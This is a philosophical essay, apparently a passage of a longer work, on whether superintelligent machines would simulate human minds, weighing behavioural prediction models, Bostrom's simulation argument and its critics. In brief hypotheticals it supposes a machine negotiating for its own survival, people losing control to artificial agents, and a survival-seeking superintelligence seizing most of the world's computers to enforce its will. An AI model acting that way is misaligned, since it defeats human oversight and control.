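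A machine that cared about people might have stronger reasons to simulate them than one that didn't. Yudkowsky raised his problem while working on "Friendly AI", AI designed to benefit people. If designers told such a machine to do whatever people would want after a thousand years of reflection, the obvious way for it to learn what they would want would be to simulate the reflection. A benevolent machine would presumably stop when it realized that its models were people, but by then it might have deleted a great many. One reader of *Superintelligence 12* would still call this a qualified success, on the grounds that the eventual benefits would far outweigh the harm.

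Machines with very different goals could therefore all have reason to predict people, at least early on. Whether they would simulate people depends mainly on whether another method of prediction would take fewer resources.

### Predicting people without simulating them

Behavioural models already predict people fairly well. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), the computer scientist Joon Sung Park and colleagues had an AI interview 1,052 Americans about their lives for two hours each. They gave each transcript to a language model and told it to answer as that person would. The participants and their models then filled in the same questionnaires.

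People sometimes answer the same question differently, so Park and colleagues had the participants repeat the questionnaires two weeks later. On the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, participants gave the same answer about 81 per cent of the time, while the models matched their original answers about 69 per cent of the time. The models were about 85 per cent as accurate as the participants' own later answers. They predicted people's behaviour in games played for money less well.

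Marcel Binz and colleagues described a model called Centaur in *Nature* in 2025. They took a language model that Meta had released and trained it further on more than ten million choices that some 60,000 people had made in 160 psychological experiments. Centaur then predicted the choices of people who were not in its training data, generally better than the specialized theories psychologists had developed for each task. It could also predict choices in some modified versions of the tasks.

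Critics of Centaur, including the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers, pointed out that it could repeat strings of digits far longer than any ordinary person can remember. This is a fair objection to Centaur as a theory of how people think, but it is almost reassuring about mind crime, because it shows that a program can predict human choices well without a human memory. Neither Centaur nor the interview models contain anything that corresponds to a participant's neurons.

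These results don't show that a superintelligence could do without simulated minds, because it might need much more accuracy. A model that gets three survey answers in ten wrong is good enough for market research but not for a negotiation on which the machine's survival depends. Surveys and laboratory tasks also cover familiar situations. Nobody has negotiated with a superintelligence, so there is no record of how people behave in that situation. Yudkowsky's comparison is most persuasive here, because combinations of circles could describe the planets that astronomers had already watched but could not have revealed Neptune.

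Even so, more accuracy doesn't always require more detail. Weather forecasters calculate the pressure and temperature of the air without tracking its molecules, and a grandmaster can predict a beginner's next move without knowing anything about the beginner's brain. A superintelligence could use its own understanding of people. By Binder's estimates, the chips needed to run one emulation could run about 200 copies of a superintelligent model. In most cases the machine would probably learn more by having 200 copies think about the mayor than by emulating the mayor once.

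Emulation also has a weakness as a way to predict living people. If Binder is right that no scanner can safely read a living brain in enough detail, a machine could not emulate the mayor from a scan without killing the mayor. It could only guess at wiring that would explain the mayor's behaviour. A great many brains would fit the evidence, and each would be a new person, more like Tomas than like an emulated Anna. Without a scan, simulation is therefore less accurate, but a machine that still relied on it would have a reason to try many versions.

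Much of what remains unpredictable may depend on chance events. Participants in the interview study contradicted about a fifth of their answers within two weeks, and tiny differences between an emulation and its original tend to grow. So even a perfect copy of the mayor made last month might not make the same choice as the mayor today. A superintelligence would do better to plan for several possible choices, as people do.

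Most predictions, perhaps nearly all, would therefore probably come from models much simpler than a human brain, so mass simulation for prediction is possible but far from certain. Some of those simpler models might still be complicated enough to have experiences.

### When a model of Anna becomes a person

Suppose a superintelligence starts from Anna's letters and gradually improves its model of her. The table below lists stages the model might pass through, with a functionalist's verdict on each in the last column.

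| Model | How it answers a question | Is it a person? |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | It continues a text in Anna's style | Almost certainly not |
| Interview model with a diary | It looks up facts about Anna and works out what she would say | Probably not |
| Model of Anna's mental life | Beliefs, moods and wishes affect one another much as hers did | Possibly |
| Emulation | It computes what her neurons would do | Probably |

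Functionalists can agree about the first and last rows of the table and still disagree about the third. If consciousness depends on how beliefs, feelings and attention interact, a program might be conscious without simulating any neurons. If it depends on finer details of the brain's activity, only something close to an emulation would be conscious. The accuracy of a program's answers can't settle whether it is conscious, since a simple model may predict a person with regular habits almost perfectly.

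The neuroscientist Anil Seth takes a biological view of consciousness and rejects the idea that complex computation can give rise to it, as the journalist Nathan Gardels reports in *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious* (Gardels, 2026). If Seth is right, none of the models in the table would be conscious, and a machine could run and delete trillions of emulations on ordinary computers without harming anyone.

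It can also be hard to say whether a model is a separate mind. An actor playing Hamlet may weep real tears without creating a second person, and a conscious superintelligence might similarly imagine Anna's grief without creating anyone else to feel it. One reader of Yudkowsky's post wondered whether novelists torture their characters, then decided that characters probably lack the necessary detail, though a better imagination might supply it. One plausible sign that a model of Anna was a separate mind would be that it had its own beliefs and wishes, which persisted and guided it whatever the larger machine believed.

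Yudkowsky proposed dealing with the uncertainty by looking for a "nonperson predicate", a test that returns 0 or 1 for any program and never returns 0 for a person. A result of 0 would prove that a program was safe to run and delete, while a result of 1 would mean that it might be a person. The test could wrongly flag many harmless programs and still be useful. A test that always returned 1 would satisfy the definition, but no program could be cleared to run. It is harder to find a test that clears the models a machine needs, and Yudkowsky admitted that he had none.

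When a reader asked why the AI couldn't work out the answer for itself, the reply was that the AI would have to understand consciousness without ever simulating anything conscious. That is a real obstacle, but it may be possible to overcome. A machine could begin with models so simple that hardly anybody would call them conscious, and study the brains of living volunteers. As another precaution, *Mindcrime* suggests building machines that don't model human minds in much detail, though they might still be able to do some important jobs.

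Yudkowsky also asked whether a human mind is the simplest mind that can have experiences. If animals have experiences, it almost certainly isn't. A rough model of Anna might therefore be able to suffer without being anything like a human being, and so might programs that don't represent people. According to Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics*, Nathan Rourke's book *Mind Crime* (2025) uses "mind crime" to mean the abuse and suffering of digital minds in general. In this wider sense, mind crime could happen on an enormous scale even if no people were simulated.

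### Research on simulated people

Scientists might simulate people to study how the mind works. In *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks* (2023), the philosopher Saad discusses simulations that model at least tens of thousands of minds and their interactions. Saad suggests that researchers could use them to study how to prevent disasters, how a society's values change, or what enhancing people's intelligence would do. As an early step, Saad cites a 2023 experiment that put 25 agents running on ChatGPT into a virtual social setting.

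Saad gives rough probabilities for the next century:

- If neither a catastrophe nor strict regulation halts technological progress, there is a better than 90 per cent chance that somebody will run thousands of these large simulations for research, entertainment or economic purposes.
- There is about a 60 per cent chance that large simulations with conscious minds will become feasible.
- If they do, there is about a 60 per cent chance that people will deliberately run thousands of them, a 40 per cent chance that people will do so without realizing that the minds are conscious, and a 25 per cent chance that nobody will run them on that scale.

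The last three figures add up to more than 100 per cent because people might run some conscious simulations knowingly and others unknowingly. Multiplying 0.6 by 0.75 gives a 45 per cent chance of large numbers of conscious simulations, which would contain at least tens of millions of minds. The chance of that many simulated people is at most 45 per cent, because the minds need not be human. Even in such a future, Saad expects simulations without conscious minds to outnumber those with them.

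In these estimates, there is a 25 per cent chance that nobody runs conscious simulations on a large scale once they are feasible. The largest part of that, about 15 points, comes from the possibility that people lose control to artificial agents that choose not to run them. A universal ban accounts for about 5 points.

Superintelligent systems might make large research simulations unnecessary by answering the same questions without them, but Saad argues that we cannot safely assume this will happen before such simulations become available. This seems right for simulations of many simple agents, since people can already build small ones. It is less convincing for simulations of human brains, because emulation now looks likely to come after superintelligence. For brain simulations, the more important question is whether a superintelligence would use them itself.

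A superintelligent system might simulate people because even great intelligence can't always predict an outcome without simulating it. In the Game of Life, the only general way to learn what a complicated pattern will do is to run it. The same may be true of some questions about crowds and brains. But researchers can usually choose how much detail to simulate. To find out how a rumour spreads through a town, they need to know who talks to whom and roughly how credulous people are, and behavioural models could supply both.

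Medical research provides a stronger case for simulating whole people. Suppose a laboratory wants a drug that relieves depression without dulling other feelings. A model trained on what patients have said cannot show what an entirely new molecule will do, so the laboratory needs a model of the brain's chemistry. Testing ten thousand candidate drugs on a thousand patients each would require ten million simulated patients. Running them all at once, at 20,000 chips each, would take about 2,000 times the chip supply that Binder forecasts for 2027. That would be impossible at first, but feasible after a decade or so if the supply doubled every year. A superintelligence could simulate fewer whole people by ruling out most of the drugs in advance, or by simulating only the circuits involved in mood.

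Simulated tests would also raise an ethical problem. Saad notes that they might spare people suffering, or allow subjects to consent where ordinary tests could not. But a simulated patient accurate enough to reveal how a drug feels may really be depressed, so the accuracy that makes the patient useful to researchers is also a reason for an ethics committee to protect it. *The Interests of Digital Minds* adds that there are no agreed criteria for deciding when a system has experiences. A committee might therefore have to choose between forbidding valuable research and permitting what could be torture.

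### Simulated company

People might also want simulated minds for company. Holly Elmore, a critic of AI development, has described telling an engineer at Anthropic that she worried human contact might become scarcer if people no longer needed one another for anything practical. The engineer answered that "most interactions will be simulated in the Singularity". As Elmore tells it, he meant that everyone would have a private virtual world, with versions of their friends who wanted whatever the user wanted. The real friends would have no say in how others used their likenesses.

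This is one engineer's opinion as a critic remembers it, so it is weak evidence of what AI companies plan. But if each of 8.3 billion people had ten conscious companions, there would be 83 billion simulated people. If only one person in a thousand had ten, there would still be 83 million.

Most users would not need a companion to be conscious, and they would have good reasons not to want a faithful copy of a person. A real friend is sometimes busy or bored, and occasionally tells you that you are wrong. A companion designed to want what the user wants would have to differ in these ways, so an accurate emulation would be a poor product. A model that only imitated human behaviour would be easier to adjust and need far less computation.

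Some people would still want a companion who really felt affection for them. A widower might find it unbearable to talk to something that merely sounded like his wife. He couldn't tell from conversation whether the companion was conscious, so he would have to trust the seller, and a dishonest seller could save a great deal of money by supplying a chatbot. Even real demand for conscious companions could therefore produce few of them.

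One philosophical argument holds that life in such a private world would eventually destroy the user's mind. It relies on theories of what it takes to think about anything. Robert Brandom holds that thinking depends on taking part in a social practice in which people ask one another for reasons and hold one another to what they have said. John McDowell holds that it depends on perceiving and acting in a world one has to cope with. A person surrounded by companions who never object, in a world that rearranges itself to suit every wish, would have neither. The argument concludes that such a person would, in the long run, have no thoughts or experiences, however contented they appeared.

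Few people who expect private worlds would accept these theories. They tend to think that the right activity in a brain or computer is enough for a mind, whatever surrounds it. The argument also applies only to people who never leave. It would not affect someone who spent evenings in a private world but still met other people outside it, and even a permanent resident might keep thinking for a while because of memories of an earlier life.

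The conclusion is hard to believe even of permanent residents, because almost any virtual world interesting enough to live in would give them something to be wrong about. A man could overlook a check in a game of chess with his virtual friends, or forget where he had left his virtual glasses. If he wanted companions who could surprise him or win an argument, they would have to be more like real people. Whether the machine would then have to create a mind to satisfy him would depend on how long a behavioural model could imitate such companions convincingly.

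## What the simulation argument shows about superintelligence

If advanced civilizations often simulate people, most people who believe they live in an ordinary physical world may be mistaken, and we could be among them. Nick Bostrom developed this idea into the simulation argument in a 2003 paper, *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* It is easy to read the paper as support for the entailment claim, but Bostrom doesn't conclude that advanced civilizations will simulate anyone. He concludes that at least one of three things is true:

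1. Nearly all civilizations like ours end before they are able to run ancestor simulations.
2. Nearly none of the civilizations that are able to run ancestor simulations choose to do so.
3. We are almost certainly living in a simulation.

Bostrom calls a civilization "posthuman" once it has most of the technology that the laws of physics and its supplies of matter and energy allow. He assumes that a computer would have experiences if it reproduced the workings of a human brain in fine enough detail, perhaps synapse by synapse. He estimates that simulating the mental life of everyone who has ever lived would take 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations, and that a computer the size of a planet could perform 10⁴² operations a second. Binder's figure of up to 10¹⁸ operations a second for one emulation would raise that total to about 10³⁸ operations. The planet-sized computer could still perform enough operations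 every second to simulate thousands of such histories.

### Counting the simulated

Bostrom's formula for the share of people who are simulated comes from a simple count. Let p be the share of civilizations that become able to run ancestor simulations, q the share of those that run them, and N the average number that each of these runs. Suppose there are C civilizations, and that an average of H people live in each one before it ends or gains this ability. Then C × H people live outside any simulation. The number of civilizations that run simulations is p × q × C. If each simulation also contains H people, there are p × q × C × N × H simulated people. Dividing this by the total number of people, simulated or not, and cancelling C and H gives the simulated share:

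f = pqN / (pqN + 1).

The values in the table are illustrative.

| p | q | N | pqN | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 million | 100 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 1 million | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.0000001 | 1 million | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 0.0000001 | 1 trillion | 1,000 | 0.999 |

Suppose that each civilization that runs simulations runs a million of them. If one capable civilization in a hundred runs simulations, 99 per cent of people are simulated. If only one in ten million does, the share falls to 0.1 per cent, with p and N unchanged.

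Bostrom uses what he calls a bland indifference principle to get from f to a conclusion about us. If 99 per cent of people with experiences like ours are simulated, and we have no evidence about which group we belong to, we should be 99 per cent confident that we are simulated. Similarly, a patient in a trial where 99 out of 100 people receive a placebo should expect to have received the placebo.

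If N is very large, even a tiny q is enough, as the last row of the table shows. Bostrom's second possibility therefore requires almost complete agreement among capable civilizations. It also requires agreement within them, because a civilization counts towards q if even a few of its members want to run simulations and have the means to do so. This is Hanson's point about small fractions again, and it is the most persuasive part of the argument.

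The formula is less robust if simulations are small. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *Let's Hope We're Not Living in a Simulation* (2024) that a simulation might well be small or brief. If each one contained ten thousand people, and the history it imitated had contained a hundred billion, the number of simulated people would fall by a factor of ten million. With pqN at 100, f would be about 0.00001.

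*Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously* (Chalmers, 2024) replies that a small simulation of modern life would be hard to keep small. Suppose a simulation contains only New York. If a resident returns from San Francisco with detailed memories of the trip, the simulation has to generate those memories. It also has to generate the foreign news the resident reads and the video calls with distant friends. The obvious way to produce all of this is to simulate the other places and the people in them. Chalmers allows that isolated populations in earlier periods might be easier to simulate alone, and so might a single person who has just woken up and hasn't yet thought about the outside world.

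### Where superintelligence enters the formula

Superintelligence would probably raise p, because superintelligent machines could develop the necessary technology much sooner than people could. But according to the entailment claim, which is mainly about q and N, those able to simulate people would do so in great numbers. Bostrom's argument doesn't establish this. One of the outcomes it allows is that "nearly none choose to", so someone can accept the whole argument and still expect superintelligent machines never to simulate anyone.

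Raising p cannot make up for a very low q. If one capable civilization in ten million runs a million simulations, f is 0.001 when p is 0.01. If every civilization built a superintelligence and p rose to 1, f would rise only to about 0.09.

The formula also counts only people whose experiences are like ours. A billion emulated lawyers who knew they were emulations would amount to mass emulation, but they would add nothing to f, because none of us could be one of them. If we do live in a simulation, somebody has already simulated people, but it doesn't follow that our own machines will, since whoever runs our simulation might end it first.

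*I Dream of AIXI*, a post on LessWrong, attempts to show that q must be close to 1. AIXI is the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent. It predicts what will happen next by considering every program that could have produced its observations so far. Each ℓ-bit program gets a weight of 2^−ℓ, so simpler explanations count for more. The post infers that any sufficiently powerful intelligence, "no matter what its goals or motivations", will create many simulations, and that these will eventually include conscious people. A companion piece, *Dreams of AIXI*, dismisses questions about motive on the grounds that running simulations is the core of intelligence.

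If this were right, it would establish the entailment claim directly. But AIXI can consider every program only because the model assumes unlimited computing power. A real machine has limited computing power, and it can often predict people without reproducing their thoughts, as the language model Centaur does to some extent. Greater intelligence might help a machine find better shortcuts and so need fewer detailed simulations.

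### Dainton and Prinz on the singularity

The philosopher Barry Dainton connects the simulation argument with the intelligence explosion in *On singularities and simulations* (2012). Such an explosion should eventually produce computers that can sustain virtual worlds with vast populations, on a scale and of a complexity far beyond any we can build. According to Uziel Awret's *Introduction* (2012) to the journal symposium that included the essay, Dainton concludes that we may be considerably more likely to live in such a world already than it seems.

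In the earlier *Innocence Lost* (2002), Dainton broadened the simulation argument to cover the possibility that computers cannot be conscious. Our descendants could still connect living brains to a computer-generated world. If we were such brains, we would be wrong about our surroundings, but we would not be simulated persons, because nobody would be computing our minds. Dainton's reasoning is strongest on what an intelligence explosion would make possible. It supports a high p and a high N, but bears much less on whether the machines would want to use this ability.

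Jesse Prinz, another contributor to the symposium, draws a gloomier conclusion. In Awret's summary, Prinz holds that either we are already uploads and the singularity has happened, or we are not uploads and it never will happen. We are doomed in both cases on this view, though Prinz adds that we have nothing to worry about. Chalmers reconstructs the reasoning as follows. If a singularity is likely, superintelligent beings have probably created many more simulated people than there are unsimulated ones, so we are probably simulated. Our creators would not want us to build a superintelligence that might threaten them, so they will probably destroy us before we do.

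Chalmers replies that most simulations are probably unobserved. Scientists today leave simulations running overnight and collect the results in the morning, and superintelligent beings might likewise run millions of universes and study only the statistics. The simulations they watch pose the greatest danger to them, because a clever mind inside could influence an observer. If nobody is watching ours, its creators have less reason to fear us.

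This answers the claim that our creators would destroy us in self-defence, but it is not very reassuring. If somebody runs a simulation to collect statistics at the end, the people in it could disappear when the run finishes, even if nobody ever noticed them.

Prinz's either-or also omits the possibility that superintelligence is common but the machines have little interest in simulating people. His conclusion that we are probably simulated depends on the assumption that superintelligence brings mass simulation, so his argument cannot be evidence for that assumption.

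### Reasoning backwards from our own situation

Prinz's reasoning can also count against the entailment claim. Suppose there is an even chance that pqN is 100, so that nearly everyone is simulated, and an even chance that it is 0.001, so that almost nobody is. If you then learned that you were not simulated, the probability of the first case would fall from 50 per cent to about 1 per cent, because only about one person in a hundred is unsimulated in that case, while almost everyone is in the second. Anyone who is sure that we live in the physical world would therefore have a reason to doubt that advanced civilizations commonly simulate people like us.

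This result depends on a disputed question about what people can infer from their own existence. Under the self-indication assumption, which Carl Shulman and Bostrom used in their contribution to the same symposium, your existence is evidence for theories on which more people exist. The case in which pqN is 100 contains about a hundred times as many people as the other case, so you should have been about 99 per cent confident of it at first. Learning that you were unsimulated would lower your confidence only to 50 per cent.

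On the self-indication assumption, then, our existence is strong evidence that many people are simulated. That conclusion seems too easy, since the assumption favours any theory with a large enough population, whatever its other merits. Philosophers call the general subject anthropic reasoning, and it is one of the three topics of Joseph Carlsmith's *A Stranger Priority?* (2022), a thesis on finding the most effective ways to do good. While anthropic reasoning remains unsettled, the number of people a theory predicts is a poor reason to believe the entailment claim.

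### What could block the simulations

Chalmers has since replaced Bostrom's three possibilities with two. Either there are "sim blockers" (conditions that prevent the creation of many humanlike simulated people), or we are probably simulated. His blockers include Bostrom's first two possibilities, that civilizations die out first or choose not to run simulations, as well as others, such as the possibility that conscious humanlike simulations cannot exist.

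Most of the sim blockers would also defeat the claim that superintelligent machines would entail mass emulation of human minds. Chalmers puts the probability that we live in a simulation at 25 per cent or so at least. He also thinks that we probably are simulated if there are no blockers, so he can hardly put the probability of there being none much above a quarter, which leaves about three quarters for at least one blocker. *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, by the philosopher Keith Raymond Harris, reports that Bostrom has put the chance that we are simulated at around 20 per cent.

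Some of the blockers, such as early extinction, might also prevent superintelligence, so these figures are not probabilities of mass simulation given superintelligence. If, for illustration, a third of Chalmers's 75 per cent came from such blockers, excluding them would leave 25 points for mass simulation out of 75, a probability of one third. That is a serious possibility, but far from the near-certainty that a causal entailment would require.

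Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher of biology and mind, thinks even Chalmers's figure is much too high. In *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy* (2023), he asks why anybody would bother to simulate a world like ours. A research project could usually simulate a small region for a short time instead of a whole world. As entertainment, a world with this much suffering would be rather sadistic. The machines in the film *The Matrix* use people as a source of electricity, which makes no sense because the machines would have to feed them.

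Godfrey-Smith also objects to answering such questions with "who knows why they'd do it?" The simulation argument is supposed to draw a strange conclusion from what we already believe about science and about what intelligent agents want. Each time a supporter appeals to unknown purposes instead, the argument gets weaker.

Chalmers answers that the motives for running simulations are obvious, because people already run them for science, engineering and prediction. If simulating whole universes became cheap, scientists would want to try different physical laws and compare the results. He thinks these motives give simulators a positive reason to go ahead, although ethics, expense or lack of interest could still stop them.

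He is right that a motive exists, but his example is a motive for simulating physics rather than people. Many universes with different laws might contain nothing like a person, and a cosmologist comparing galaxies would not need detailed minds in any of them. Research into human history or medicine would be a better reason to simulate people, though researchers in those fields would also have more opportunity to use simpler models.

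Chalmers then suggests that a sceptic should accept at least a 1 per cent chance that most humanlike beings are simulated. The figure comes from multiplying a 10 per cent chance that conscious humanlike simulations are possible by an independent 10 per cent chance that unsimulated beings would create many of them. Chalmers considers 1 per cent enough to take the idea seriously.

In his short rejoinder *Simulation Scenarios* (2025), Godfrey-Smith accepts the first 10 per cent but not the second. Somebody would have to create billions of people in enough detail to include every hot shower, skateboard crash and lungful of smoke. He thinks this is extremely unlikely, "not 10% or 1% unlikely." He also points out that feasibility and motivation are connected, because a harder project requires more commitment.

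That connection weakens his own case if superintelligence exists. If machines made detailed simulation easy, it would require less commitment, so a minor interest in human history might be enough to motivate it. But making simulation easier would not create an interest where there was none, and a superintelligence would also make competing research methods easier.

### Doubts about simulated experience

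Godfrey-Smith bases much of his doubt about conscious simulations on how brains work. Besides the spikes that neurons send to one another, brains have slower electrical rhythms that spread over large regions. The fly researcher Bruno van Swinderen thinks the spikes and rhythms affect each other, and that both matter to experience. A neuron that fires slightly earlier or later may join a different group of active neurons. Godfrey-Smith would bet something like this is true. A computer could store numbers that describe the rhythms, but he doubts this would reproduce whatever they contribute to experience.

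Godfrey-Smith uses the same details against the argument from gradual replacement, which assumes that artificial parts leave a person's behaviour exactly as it was. He thinks that any new material would change the timing of the brain's activity, and therefore the person's behaviour, if only by a millisecond or a millimetre at first. Without the assumption of identical behaviour, there is no guarantee that experience stays the same.

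Chalmers replies that biological noise disturbs the timing of neurons, so a humanlike brain cannot depend on perfect precision. A copy needs to be accurate only to within that noise. The parts of a computer also affect one another, so he thinks a simulation can contain the same pattern of activity as a brain, not just a description of it. The point about noise is a good answer to the demand for perfect copies. But his reply doesn't settle whether the pattern is enough for consciousness, and Chalmers accepts that biological views remain serious possibilities.

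The philosopher Claus Beisbart raises a related doubt in *Are We Sims?* In his view, the simulation argument rests on a close analogy between a brain and the hardware that simulates it. He concludes that the hardware is a physical model of the brain, but not in a way that is enough to support the argument.

Summers and Arvan (2021), in *Two New Doubts About Simulation Arguments*, reach a more radical conclusion from two theories of consciousness. Panpsychism holds that consciousness, or something that gives rise to it, is a basic property of matter, like mass or charge. Panqualityism holds that qualities such as redness exist throughout the physical world, whether or not anyone experiences them. On either theory, what a brain is made of may matter as much to consciousness as how its parts interact.

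Summers and Arvan compare a mercury thermometer with a digital one. Mercury expands as the temperature rises. A digital device can represent that expansion in ones and zeros, but nothing in it expands. They suggest that brains work more like the mercury, through quantities that vary continuously, and that a digital simulation of a brain might have incoherent experiences or none. A non-digital computer might do better, but engineers might have to build an actual brain to reproduce all the relevant physical properties.

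If so, we could be in a simulation only as living brains connected to a computer. Summers and Arvan think few advanced beings would choose this, since people who enter virtual worlds usually want to be wizards or rock stars, and lives like ours contain too much boredom and suffering. Their argument shows how much Bostrom's conclusion depends on an assumption he mostly took for granted, though they don't claim that either theory of consciousness is true.

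If no simulation is conscious, and we are sure that we are conscious, then we can be sure that we are not simulations, even if superintelligent machines run detailed models of billions of people.

### The fear of being switched off

Harris gives a reason to think Bostrom's second possibility is likely. He builds on the philosopher Preston Greene's argument that ancestor simulations could be dangerous for those who run them. Suppose an unsimulated civilization runs a thousand histories, and the people in each history eventually run a thousand of their own. The second level would then contain a million histories, and the third would contain a billion. The original computer would have to run them all. If it could handle a million histories at once, it would be overloaded before the second level was complete.

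If the simulations failed or were deliberately shut down, the people on the original planet might lose only an experiment, but everyone inside the simulations could die. To protect their own world, civilizations at lower levels might also switch off any simulation whose inhabitants began to run simulations. Harris concludes that any civilization unsure whether it is simulated has a strong reason not to simulate conscious people.

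Some civilizations might be reckless, as people have been about nuclear weapons and climate change. Harris answers that those problems persist largely because of ignorance and because each country depends on what the others do, whereas a civilization can protect itself by not running simulations. An advanced civilization's survival is also some evidence that it takes dangers seriously.

But this protection is incomplete by Harris's own account. If another civilization at the same level overloads the shared computer, careful neighbours may die too. And if nearly everyone refrains from running simulations, few people are simulated, so the danger that persuaded them to refrain mostly disappears. Greene emphasizes this instability. A civilization might decide to be cautious, then abandon its caution after noticing that others would reason the same way.

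The danger from heavy computing also applies to work that doesn't involve simulating people. If somebody is simulating us, their computer must reproduce the results of our computers. A superintelligence that used a trillion chips to design medicines might burden it about as much as one that used them to run human minds. Anyone who takes the risk seriously should therefore worry about building the superintelligence itself.

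Superintelligence could still make Harris's conclusion more likely if a single machine controlled most of the world's computers and wanted to survive. Such a machine could enforce its caution on everyone else. It would then have raised p by making simulations possible and lowered q by preventing them.

### The physical cost

The astrophysicist Franco Vazza argues in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe* (2025) that a universe like ours could not simulate itself, or even the Earth. He starts from a physical limit on how much information a region of space can contain, which depends on the area of its surface. He then uses the minimum energy that it takes to erase information. At absolute temperature T, erasing n bits takes at least

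E = n × k × T × ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy.

The visible universe doesn't contain enough energy to store a complete description of another universe like it. Starting a simulation of the Earth in the finest possible detail would require converting all the stars of a typical globular cluster into energy, and each further step would take about as much energy again.

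Vazza also considers a coarser simulation, with just enough detail to agree with observations of high-energy neutrinos, particles that can pass through the planet. Storing the initial description would take only about as much energy as the Sun radiates in two minutes, but even a computer made from a black hole would take geological ages to calculate one simulated second.

Eliott Edge and Chad Ashton Brown (2026) published a commentary on Vazza's paper in the same journal. In *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, they explain that Bostrom had already called simulating the whole universe at the quantum level "obviously infeasible". He required only that simulated people notice nothing wrong. The program could leave out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior, and wait to fill in what a microscope would show until somebody looked through it. Bostrom makes the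 same reply to Vazza in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*.

Vazza briefly considers this less computationally demanding kind of simulation, but says that keeping many people's experiences consistent would soon become as demanding as simulating the planet once those people began doing experiments. Edge and Brown rightly object that he asserts this without arguing for it. Chalmers's example of New York shows that consistency can make a simulation grow until it includes most of the world's people, but it gives no reason to compute every particle beneath their feet.

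*Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (2025) claims that the simulation hypothesis is logically impossible. It argues that a complete theory of physics must include truths that no algorithm can reach, so no computer could reproduce the universe. *Provability vs. Execution* (2025), a comment on the paper, replies that a computer can carry out a process even if some facts about that process are unprovable. Physics would rule out simulation only if no algorithm could compute the step from one moment to the next, and nobody has found a case of this. The reply is convincing. A computer can run the Game of Life, for example, even though no algorithm can determine for every starting pattern whether it will eventually die out.

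Some quantum systems may be too hard to simulate in practice. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible signs of advanced civilizations, cites a 2017 result by Ringel and Kovrizhin that the difficulty of simulating one quantum effect on ordinary computers grows exponentially. This would matter for simulated people only if human thought depended on such an effect, or if the simulated people built laboratories to study it.

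Supporters of the simulation hypothesis can also reply that all these calculations use the physics of our universe, while whoever is simulating us might live in a universe with different laws. Popular Science's *Why we (probably) aren’t living in a computer simulation* attributes this reply to Vopson and Moreno. Vazza accepts that his result doesn't apply to such a universe. But defenders of the entailment claim can't use this reply, because any superintelligence we build will have to run its simulations under our physics.

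The physics of our universe seems to allow for simulating humanity. By Binder's figures, there could be enough chips to simulate everyone alive today after about twenty-one years of yearly doubling. But at one to five times human speed, simulating a century of history would take between twenty and a hundred years, so a superintelligence that wanted an answer sooner would have to use a simpler model.
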